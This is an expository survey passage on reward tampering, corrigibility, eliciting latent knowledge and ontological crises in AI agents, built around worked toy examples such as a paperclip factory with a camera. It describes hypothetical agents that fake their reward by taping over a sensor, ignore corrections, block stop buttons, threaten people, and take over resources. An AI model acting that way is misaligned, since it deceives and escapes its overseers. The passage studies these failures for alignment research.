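Another approach treats the user's intended goal as a hidden fact about the world, which the agent infers from what the user says and does. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The agent can't alter the intended goal, and under assumptions like those above, its only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative. In the diamond grid, if the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes straight to the user and then pursues the right goal. It would not change its mind because of a source it knew to be unreliable.

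These inferences require a likelihood, the probability of each statement or action by the user given each possible goal. Suppose the factory program gives paperclips and staples even odds, and the owner says "paperclips". If the program assumes that the owner states the true goal nine times out of ten, it becomes 90% sure of paperclips. If it has threatened the owner and assumes that a threatened owner would say "paperclips" whatever the true goal is, it stays at 50%.

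No data can show which assumption is right, because the program never observes the goal. An owner who wants staples and asks for them leaves the same record as one who wants paperclips but always asks for staples instead. The designers therefore have to specify the likelihood themselves. One suggestion is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the intended goal, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. An agent with the wrong likelihood may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

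The counterfactual method avoids this difficulty because the agent only has to predict which reward function the user would install, and it can observe users installing reward functions. But the agent then uses whatever reward function the user would have installed, even if the user would have made a mistake.

### Restricting the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, leave the goal-learning process alone and restrict what the agent may do. Their agent treats a reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and it has two sets of beliefs. One set, B, predicts which state an action will lead to and what reward the agent will receive there. The other set, C, gives a probability to each candidate utility function, and so to each reward that a state might deserve. The value of an action a is

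V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where s is a state, r a reward and u a utility function. This formula doesn't prevent wireheading on its own. An agent that receives reward r in state s concludes that s is worth r, so V(a) is just the expected reward.

They illustrate this with a chess agent that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a goal under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a goal under which a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent could lose deliberately and set its reward sensor to show 1. It would take this reading as proof of the second goal, so it values the plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

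The constraint is that the agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

In the lost position, C assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent fixes the sensor, B assigns that reward probability 1, which disagrees with C, so the agent may not fix it. If the agent leaves the sensor alone, the two probabilities agree and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

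Everitt and Hutter prove that for every permitted action, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward is no longer in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The constraint also keeps the agent's expected beliefs about the goal equal to its present ones, but the reward it actually receives can still change those beliefs. The designers don't need to list the actions that count as wireheading or work out how the agent represents its sensors.

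Everitt and Hutter reject the simpler design of maximising the shorter formula directly, because over many steps an agent built this way would resist learning, as realistic agents do.

The proof assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest, and that at least one action passes the test. To conclude that the agent learns the true goal, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor is honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Designers could try to derive C from B using a few states where they know the sensor is honest. In a toy model with seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. In a realistic system, B and C will match only approximately, and how closely they need to match is an open question.

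The theorem also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The constraint still permits some tampering. Every candidate goal predicts a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test, although the agent has nothing to gain by jamming it.

### Planning in a deliberately inaccurate world

Everitt and Hutter's design requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree, whereas Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) deliberately makes two models disagree. The agent acts and gathers observations in the learning world. At every step, it uses those observations to build a planning world, works out the best action there, and performs that action in the learning world. The planning world is normally the agent's best forecast, but Holtman changes selected parts of it.

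In one example, people can send the agent a new reward function through an input terminal. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to send itself a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. If its planning world is accurate, the agent takes over the terminal. The reward is so large that the agent would fight people for control even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

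Holtman then changes the planning world so that the function currently at the terminal scores every future step, and later signals affect neither the rewards nor the planned actions. The agent now gains nothing by sending the huge function and loses 10 paperclips. The agent still obeys a new function when one arrives, because it builds a new planning world at every step. Holtman uses the same method for an emergency stop button, which works in the learning world but has no effect in the planning world.

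This terminal agent is essentially the agent that ignores changes to its goal. Unlike an agent with a counterfactual reward function, it doesn't prepare for corrections it could foresee, but it accepts corrections provoked by its own behaviour.

The agent is indifferent only to the signal from the terminal, so it may still want the terminal itself for scrap metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and provide a closer supply of scrap. The agent also plans with a model in which the terminal doesn't work, which makes its predictions wrong about everything that depends on the terminal working, including how people behave. In earlier simulations by Holtman, the people in this model ended up physically attacking the agent because they couldn't correct it. The agent then bases its real actions partly on a conflict that real people, whose terminal works, may have no reason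 to start.

The agent may also find indirect reasons to interfere. A paperclip maximiser might plan to threaten people into helping it, and predict that the threats would work better if it first blocked access to the stop button. Holtman adds a mechanism that shuts the agent down if its expected utility rises above a set limit, but doesn't claim that any combination of safeguards eliminates the risk.

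### Predicting a history that never happens

An agent with a counterfactual reward function has to learn what people would have done in circumstances that never arise. Everitt and colleagues say it can do so if the user's updates result from stable causes that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual histories. A factory program that has seen its owner choose a goal on several idle mornings has good evidence for its prediction, and much more than a program that has forged orders every morning since it was switched on.

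*Look Back* (2026) gives a bound on the error when an agent uses a learned world model to answer questions of this kind. The method starts from something that actually happened, works out what part luck must have played, and runs the model again with the same luck but a different action. A learned model is bound to be somewhat wrong about how luck is distributed, but this error cancels out. What remains is an error of at most

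(1 + Λ)ε + Λε_inv

where ε is the model's own error, ε_inv is the error in working out the luck, and Λ is a constant. If Λ is 2, ε is 0.01 and ε_inv is 0.005, the answer is off by at most 0.04. This is an encouraging result, but it is about a single step. A counterfactual reward function may depend on a long alternative history that includes a person's decisions, and errors could build up along the way.

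Even with perfect predictions, the program could ignore corrections. Suppose it is making staples, and the owner finds that they are dangerously sharp and orders it to stop. Under the harmless policy, it would have made no staples and the owner would have given no order, so the program carries on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore an update that would not have been made under the harmless policy. Such updates include every correction prompted by the agent's own misbehaviour, and designers most need it to accept those.

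One proposal is that the agent should also ignore possible changes to the learning process itself, so that it has no reason to prevent them. If the counterfactual goal caused trouble, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the currently installed reward function. The agent would then accept the three o'clock order. But this works only if the user notices the problem and replaces the process in time.

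The agent may also do harm to learn its goal. Suppose the program puts the chance that the genuine orders favour staples at 60%. If it has to guess, it does best to make paperclips, for an expected score of 0.4 × 90 = 36. If it finds out first, its expected score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60. The information is worth 24 points whether the program gets it by reading the order book or by breaking into the owner's office. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user, and direct learning creates the same incentive.

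The user's uninfluenced preferences aren't always clearly the right ones to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. He would rate the first one at −100 and later ones at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A counterfactual reward function would prevent this, as long as the harmless policy showed him no conspiracy theories.

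But the same arithmetic could apply to a change that Bob would be right to welcome. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot for Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises his initial preferences will encourage those patterns. Scoring it by what he would have wanted without therapy could have the same effect, because therapy is meant to change him in ways that would not otherwise happen. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

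Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want uninfluenceable learning therefore have to settle much in advance, including what their instructions refer to. If the goal is whatever the mother would say when asked, they have to define "mother" and "asked" in terms the agent can use, and a careless definition might also fit a recording of her voice.

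## How the goal is tied to a thing rather than to the signs of it

A good recording of the mother's voice sounds just like her. If an agent has learned what "the mother says" means only from sounds, nothing in its experience shows whether its goal concerns her or the sound of her voice. The same problem arises for a paperclip maximiser, whose goal could concern paperclips or pictures of them.

### Two readings of one record

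Suppose the factory's owner never writes a goal down. Instead, software counts the paperclips in a picture from the warehouse camera every evening and sends the number to the program. The program treats this number as evidence of what its goal is. On the "warehouse reading", the number measures the paperclips in the warehouse, and the program should make more of them. On the "camera reading", the number measures the paperclips in the picture.

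For 1,000 days the picture is accurate. The software miscounts one day in a hundred, so both readings give a correct count a probability of 0.99. Write W and C for the two readings and x_t for the number on day t. Then

P(W | x) / P(C | x) = P(W) / P(C) × Π_t P(x_t | W) / P(x_t | C)

Every factor in the product is 1, so the odds after 1,000 days are the same as before the first. Suppose the camera interpretation takes three more bits to describe because its description has to include a lens and some software. Hibbard's weighting by length then starts the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of the warehouse, and they stay there. The owner can't see the difference in the program's behaviour either, as long as making paperclips is the only way to fill the picture.

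The readings predict different numbers when the picture differs from what is in the warehouse. Suppose the program tapes a photograph of 500 paperclips over the lens while the warehouse holds 100, and the software reports 500. The probability of that report is 0.99 under the camera reading and at most 0.01 under the warehouse reading, so the odds shift from 8 to 1 in favour of the warehouse reading to about 12 to 1 against it. The program is now correct that its numbers come from the picture, but it has misjudged what the owner wanted.

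If the owner instead covers the lens with the photograph, counts by hand and enters 100, the odds rise to 792 to 1 in favour of the warehouse. But 100 is also what the program would expect if its goal were whatever number somebody enters. The owner could then enter a false number and correct it later, but the correction would be another entry.

The photograph also counts against the warehouse reading only if the number is assumed to report the stock exactly. Suppose instead that the number reports the stock but is wrong when something covers the lens. The warehouse reading then predicts 500 as confidently as the camera reading does, and the odds between them again depend on the prior odds.

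*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a general version of this, the underdetermination problem, for AI systems that infer a person's values from behaviour. Many different values fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which values the person holds.

### An agent that runs the test

The program in the factory had no particular reason to tape a photograph over the lens. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have one. The paper considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations, and finds that it can never tell the message from what the message is about. If its designers send a large reward to show that they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they like the reward being sent,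 and no observation can refute that conclusion.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, truthfully reporting how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In the "distal" model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit everything that has happened so far. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model.

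The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the cost of a test against the value of the result.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias towards the distal model.
4. It can find a cheap test.
5. With a rich enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
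6. It can probably beat weaker agents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test. Suppose the program's daily reward runs from 0 to 1, honest work earns 0.8, and a test costs one day's reward. If the camera reading is right, taping the lens will earn an extra 0.2 on every later day. At odds of 8 to 1 the program gives this reading a probability of 1/9, so the test pays if

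(1/9) × 0.2 × T > 0.8

where T is the number of days left. It pays with more than 36 days to go.

Ring and Orseau didn't show how an agent would come to be 5/6 sure of the delusion box, and this fills that gap. The program starts far below that figure, but one successful trial with the photograph raises its confidence to about 93%.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to catastrophe. Cohen expects the agent to go on using resources to protect its reward even when it is almost certain to keep it, because cutting the risk of loss from one in a million to one in ten million is still an improvement. People would need some of those resources to grow food. These assumptions are separate from the others, since a program too weak to take over anything could still tamper with its input by taping its lens.

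Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory involving the Earth and a computer that simulates chess games. If the program thought the simpler theory was a billion times more likely, it would need about four billion days at the factory's rewards to justify a test. But an agent that does useful work in the world already needs to model cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little to what it has to represent.

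### Replies to the argument

One of the podcast's hosts asks why designers can't show the agent some pieces of paper during training and tell it that these don't count. Cohen answers that the designers would have to use some signal, such as a button that marks false rewards. The proximal model then becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the new data too.

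The button does make the proximal model more complicated. If the extra clause adds five bits, the odds in favour of the factory program rise from 8:1 to 256:1, and the test needs more than 1,028 days for its benefit to outweigh the loss from running it. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could add enough complexity this way to stop the agent from considering the proximal model at all.

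Another reply, which the interview attributes to Alex Turner, is that a trained agent does not aim at reward. Training selects agents that do well, much as a breeder might pick the best dog from a litter of ten without the dogs knowing. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can succeed only by watching something, such as the score, to learn what counts as success in each game. Whatever it watches for this purpose is reward in Cohen's sense, and the agent may be able to interfere with it.

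Cohen's answer is convincing for agents that have to keep learning what their goal is, but weaker for an agent that already has a goal and judges the test by it. A person can believe that a drug would feel better than anything they have tried, and refuse it because it would change what they want. Similarly, a program that already aims at paperclips in the warehouse could consider the camera hypothesis and have no reason to act on it.

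The hosts also point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about that. Cohen thinks this is because evolution is a slow, crude optimiser, and he expects better training methods to be quicker to discard agents that don't maximise reward. That prediction doesn't follow from the six assumptions.

Designers can also deliberately build an agent that violates one of the assumptions. An agent that cares only about the next 30 days would not run the factory's 36-day test, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. The 2022 paper discusses short horizons and other approaches, such as imitating people and avoiding risk, and describes concerns about each.

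### Easy and hard wireheading

All of these agents treat a signal as defining their goal, so they have an incentive to hack whatever supplies the signal. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a forum post by Abram Demski, calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". It is easy because designers can already solve it by scoring plans with the agent's current utility function.

Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A reward learner maximises "the function in the utility module", which fits any function the agent puts there. An agent with the remedy uses the function itself.

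The problem is hard when the designers have no such function to install. For example, they may want the agent to satisfy a person, but the agent can only infer whether the person is satisfied, and it may be able to make them easier to satisfy. Dewey's pool of possible utility functions doesn't obviously solve this.

Demski shows how the hard problem can return even when the goal is out of the AI's reach. Suppose an AI is to do whatever an imaginary society would choose after deliberating under ideal conditions. It can't fully simulate the society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide, and it works out that the society would build a simulation of the real world containing an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and take over the deliberations, the AI could make its own goal easy to achieve by being the kind of agent whose copy does so.

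Demski suggests that the AI should ignore how its actions affect its estimate of its own utility, and count only their effects on the real world. This resembles a counterfactual reward function, and here too the designers have to choose whose answer counts.

### Values that refer to hidden things

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the difficulty comes from people caring about latent variables, which are quantities in their model of the world that they don't observe directly. An AI might try to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters enough to point out, the person will probably miss it and rank that world equal to a similar one without a genocide.

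The ranking honestly reflects how the pictures look, but the person cares about the people in that country, most of whom aren't in any picture. Wentworth's point also applies to someone's beliefs. If the factory's owner thinks there are 100 paperclips in the warehouse but there are only 40, the owner wants the actual number to increase, and a program that raised only the owner's estimate would have failed.

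A perfect model of how people rate options would therefore not be enough. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* warns that an agent using one would search for options that look good rather than options that are good. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible plans are honest and people would rate them at up to 90, while the other plan fakes its results and would be rated 100. An agent that picked a plan at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the fake, but one that searched all the plans for the highest rating would choose it every time.

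Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that once capabilities are sufficiently advanced, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment tends to end in catastrophe. If they are right, successful repairs on weaker systems are poor evidence that a flawed description of the goal will remain tolerable in more capable ones.

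Formal learning theory can handle rewards that depend on hidden states. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that one can replace the true reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. This substitution preserves expected utility but changes the measure of how much the agent loses through ignorance.

Suppose that one of two machines makes 10 real paperclips and the other makes none. The left machine is the working one with probability 0.6, and nothing the program could ever observe would show which one works. The program uses the left machine and expects 6 paperclips. A rival that knew which machine worked would make 10, so the program loses an expected 4 paperclips through ignorance. After the replacement, even the rival has to score the left machine at 6 and the right one at 4, so a designer who relied on those scores would think the program lost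 nothing.

### Asking the model

An agent's world model may contain facts that its sensors don't show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to train a model to report those facts. In its example, an AI system controls the many moving parts of a vault that protects a diamond. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

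Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick in some form, even though the video doesn't show it. The designers therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

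Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" finds the diamond in the predictor's description of the room. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator checks those points and puts the result into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the actions and the forecast video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

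| Is the diamond in the vault? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, video accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a false picture | Yes | No | Yes |

The training cases come from the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so training does not favour the translator. Adding cases like the bottom row would penalise the translator for its honest answer, because the person's label there is wrong.

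One way to get better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then say what happened. Suppose there are 100 software flaws that a person could find in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copies this observer now gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates an ideally careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws, gets it right, but it will still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

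AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training on data may produce a kind of understanding that would take far more computation to reach through explanations people can follow. The predictor would then still understand more than the people labelling its cases.

### Preferring the honest reporter

If the labels can't separate the reporters, the designers could penalise complexity. This would favour the translator only if its dictionary between the predictor's variables and our concepts is simpler than the simulator's whole model of human reasoning. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits, and the translator takes 1,000 for each layer of concepts between the predictor's variables and ours. The penalty favours the translator if there are five layers but the simulator if there are fifteen, and nobody knows how many a powerful predictor would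 need. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues think that cleverly chosen training cases might fix it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. The translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the thief takes it. The simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe, has to wait for the finished video. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so that nobody can ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor can now establish what people will believe before it can establish whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops at whichever fact comes first will answer that the diamond is there, even if the thief takes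 it.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the details of the predictor's internal state. The simulator can defeat this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the state but contain none of the predictor's information about the diamond.

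These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, so a counterexample shows that a bad reporter could emerge from training, not that it probably would. They saw little reason to think the problem was insurmountable and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

### What the designers have to add

Ordinary data don't change the factory program's odds, so the designers can try to choose the starting odds. With 10,000 days left, the program tests the camera reading only if it gives that reading a probability above 1 in 2,500. Making the reading 12 bits longer than its rival prevents the test, because it sets the odds at 4,096 to 1 against the reading. But a prior can't prevent accidents, such as a fault that shows 500 paperclips when there are 100. One such fault lowers the odds against the camera reading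 to about 41 to 1, and a second makes it more probable than its rival.

The designers could avoid this by telling the program that its numbers are fallible reports about the warehouse. No fault in the reports would then count against the warehouse interpretation. But if the designers were wrong about when the reports fail, the data couldn't correct that mistake, as with direct learning.

Interventions, such as covering the lens and counting by hand, give the owner real evidence. But they can distinguish only between interpretations of the goal that differ in the cases someone has arranged, and only if the owner can learn the truth without relying on the sensor.

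With access to the model's internals, the designers could attach the utility function directly to the variable for the warehouse's stock, so the program would never have to infer its goal from a signal. They first have to find that variable, and an intervention can help. If they tape up the photograph and add this to the program's model, the variable for the picture goes to 500 and the variable for the stock stays at 100. But a variable for what the owner believes also stays at 100, because the owner watched them do it, so this intervention can't distinguish that variable from the one for the stock.

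To tell whether a variable tracks the stock or the owner's belief about it, researchers have to fool the owner and have someone else supply the right answer. This works for any trick that a person can devise and explain afterwards, but it can't show which variable they have found when the program uses a trick that no person would understand.

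## What becomes of the goal when the model's basic categories change

Suppose the designers do find the variable for the warehouse's stock and attach the utility function to it. The agent keeps learning, and its best model of the world may one day have no such variable.

The standard example uses a goal chosen to be simple to state. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines scoring agents by how much diamond they create, measured as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that a precise goal like this avoids the separate difficulty of conveying complex human values to a machine.

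In a model whose basic units are atoms, "carbon" is a label that an atom can have, and a short program can use that label to count the atoms in diamond. If the agent adopts a better model that contains only nuclei and electrons, nothing in it has the label "carbon", so the program finds no diamond. A person would repair the goal by redefining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it, and a bond as electrons that two nuclei share. If the next model contains only quantum fields, even the nuclei are patterns in those fields, and the repair is much less obvious.

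*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent whose utility function is defined only over observations avoids it, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate its observations.

### Translating between two models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces an observation. For each action x, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations.

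His translation, φ, assigns to each state s of the new model a probability distribution over the states r of the old one. The new utility function is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

To choose φ, de Blanc also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones. Good maps let either model simulate the other. If we start in a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. De Blanc picks the maps that minimise

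Σ_x [ D(T_new^x ‖ ψ T_old^x φ) + D(T_old^x ‖ φ T_new^x ψ) ] + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + D(A_old ‖ A_new ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over all starting states. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. The two observation terms here follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because his printed formulas multiply tables of incompatible sizes.

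De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search from ten random starting points, and the table below shows the best map it found. The last column applies the same map to the goal of standing in the second cell, which he doesn't consider.

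| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end, as it should. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor comes back as itself only 28% of the time, because nothing in the old model matches it.

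### Where the method gives no good answer

The search produced different maps depending on where it started, so the best of ten runs may not be the best possible map. Even a perfect search would leave some cases undecided. Suppose both models include a sealed vault that contains either diamond or glass, and no action or observation ever reveals which. A map that matches diamond with diamond and a map that swaps diamond with glass both have a mismatch of zero, because the two states behave identically. De Blanc requires that the labels on states make no difference, so his method gives no basis for choosing between the maps. If the vault had a window, the two states would produce different observations and the method could distinguish them. The method is therefore least reliable for things the agent can never observe, and caring about such things is much of what makes a maximiser a realist.

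Another problem with the averaging is that no state of the new model can be worth more than the best state of the old one, since every new utility is an average of old ones. If the old model had one warehouse with room for 100 diamonds, and the agent discovers a second warehouse, filling both is worth at most 100, so the agent has no reason to use the second once it has filled the first.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he intends it only as a start on the subject. The method doesn't cover continuous models, models with different time steps or agents that get new sensors, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models.

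Soares describes his work as preliminary and sets a harder task than de Blanc does. De Blanc starts with two models that a programmer has written out, whereas Soares wants a procedure that could find diamond in a model nobody has seen yet. Scientists in past centuries thought physics was Newtonian, so the agent shouldn't consider only worlds where today's physics is right. The procedure has to inspect each world the agent considers and measure how well it meets the goal. Mennen's utility function, which scores every program that the world might run on, would need such a procedure.

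Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases, because our goals refer to what he calls "flawed and leaky abstractions". He states what the procedure must do but leaves how to do it as an open problem.

### Attaching value to propositions

The crisis arises partly because the utility function takes complete descriptions of the world as its input. If these descriptions list quarks and the goal is beauty, the function has to identify beauty from quarks. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a rational agent doesn't need such a function. He uses a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "there are 100 diamonds in the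 vault". Propositions can be joined with "and", "or" and "not", but none of them has to describe the world completely. The agent infers tables, chairs and quarks alike from experience, so none is more basic than the others.

The values have to be consistent when a proposition divides into cases. For any propositions E and A,

U(E) = [ P(E and A) · U(E and A) + P(E and not A) · U(E and not A) ] / P(E)

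An agent that learns new physics can then keep its old propositions and their values, and add more detailed propositions beneath them. Suppose it values "100 diamonds" at 100, then learns that carbon has a light and a heavy form. It thinks there is a 99% chance that the diamonds are light and a 1% chance that they are heavy. The rule requires the probability-weighted average of the two cases' values to be 100. Valuing both cases at 100 satisfies it, but so does valuing light diamonds at 101 and heavy ones at 1, because 0.99 × 101 + 0.01 × 1 = 100. The theory therefore permits the agent to strongly prefer light diamonds to heavy ones, although its old goal did not distinguish between them.

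An agent's preferences don't completely determine its utilities. By Jeffrey's theorem, as Konek presents it in a seminar on decision theory, an agent that satisfies the axioms ranks propositions by a ratio M/P, where P is a probability and M is value weighted by probability. These utilities are unique only up to transformations of the form (aU + b)/(cU + d), which can change the relative distances between outcomes as well as the scale.

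A reviewer commenting on the same page as Demski's essay agrees that the ontology problem is real but finds only "some hint of a solution" in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. A complete solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The isotope example supports this, since the theory keeps the agent consistent through the change but does not determine what it wants afterwards. The reviewer also thinks that abandoning utility functions is unnecessary, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps them but replaces ordinary expected values with ones that allow for a range of probability distributions. The reviewer concedes that this framework has its own drawbacks.

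### Concepts that a later model must contain

Designers would have less to translate if they could attach the goal to a concept that any later model would have to contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is possible. Their theorem is about two agents, but it applies equally to one agent before and after it changes its model.

Suppose the agent takes detailed measurements, X₁ and X₂, of two chips from the same stone. The old model has a hidden variable Λ for the kind of stone, diamond or glass. The theorem has two conditions:

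- Both models assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- In each model, the hidden variables explain every connection between the chips. Once their values are known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

Under these conditions, Λ is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's hidden variables, whatever they are, if and only if each chip alone determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a variable that passes this test and also explains the connection between the chips. Another example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine it almost exactly, and once it is known, distant parts provide almost no information about each other.

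The test is sufficient because everything the two chips have in common must pass through the new hidden variables. Each chip reveals the kind of stone, so the chips have that in common and the new variables must determine it. The test is also necessary because the new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, and Λ is a function of the new variable in both cases only if each chip determines Λ.

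The result also holds approximately. Suppose diamond and glass are equally likely, and a chip indicates the wrong kind 1% of the time. One chip then reduces the uncertainty about the kind of stone from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. The theorem's bound is the sum of the remaining uncertainty for each of the two chips, so any new model that exactly meets the conditions leaves at most 0.16 bits.

For a realist maximiser, this would mean that a goal defined on Λ is still defined in the new physics, even if the designers couldn't have imagined that physics. If f is the function that recovers Λ from the new variables, the agent maximises U(f(new variables)) instead of U(Λ). The theorem proves that f exists but doesn't specify what it is. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

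The conditions also exclude some important cases. The theorem applies only to measurements on which the old and new models agree, but an agent often replaces a model because it predicts badly. The theorem can still apply if the models disagree elsewhere, since new physics can agree with the old about chips of stone while differing about stars. There may also be no natural latent, and a diamond that leaves no trace in any measurement can't be one. If both measurements come through the same camera with a photograph taped over its lens, the variable they have in common may be the photograph.

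A goal usually involves many concepts at different levels, such as crystals, stones and shipments of stones. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation scores whole systems of hidden variables, as Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*. Each hidden variable has a list of the observations it helps to produce. For any set of observations, we add up the information in all the variables that contribute to it and compare the total with the information in the observations themselves. In a perfect system, the two are equal for every set.

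Suppose each chip's measurement consists of one bit for the kind of stone and one bit of random detail. One chip contains 2 bits, and the pair contains 3 because both chips share the bit for the kind of stone. A model with separate variables for the kind and for each chip's detail needs no more bits than that in either case. A model that puts all 3 bits into a single variable does equally well on the pair but needs 3 bits for one chip. The model that keeps "kind of stone" separate therefore scores better.

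Eisenstat proves that if two systems are perfect, each variable in one, together with the broader variables above it, determines its counterpart in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Real models won't be perfect, but another theorem by Eisenstat bounds the possible loss when information leaks into neighbouring concepts.

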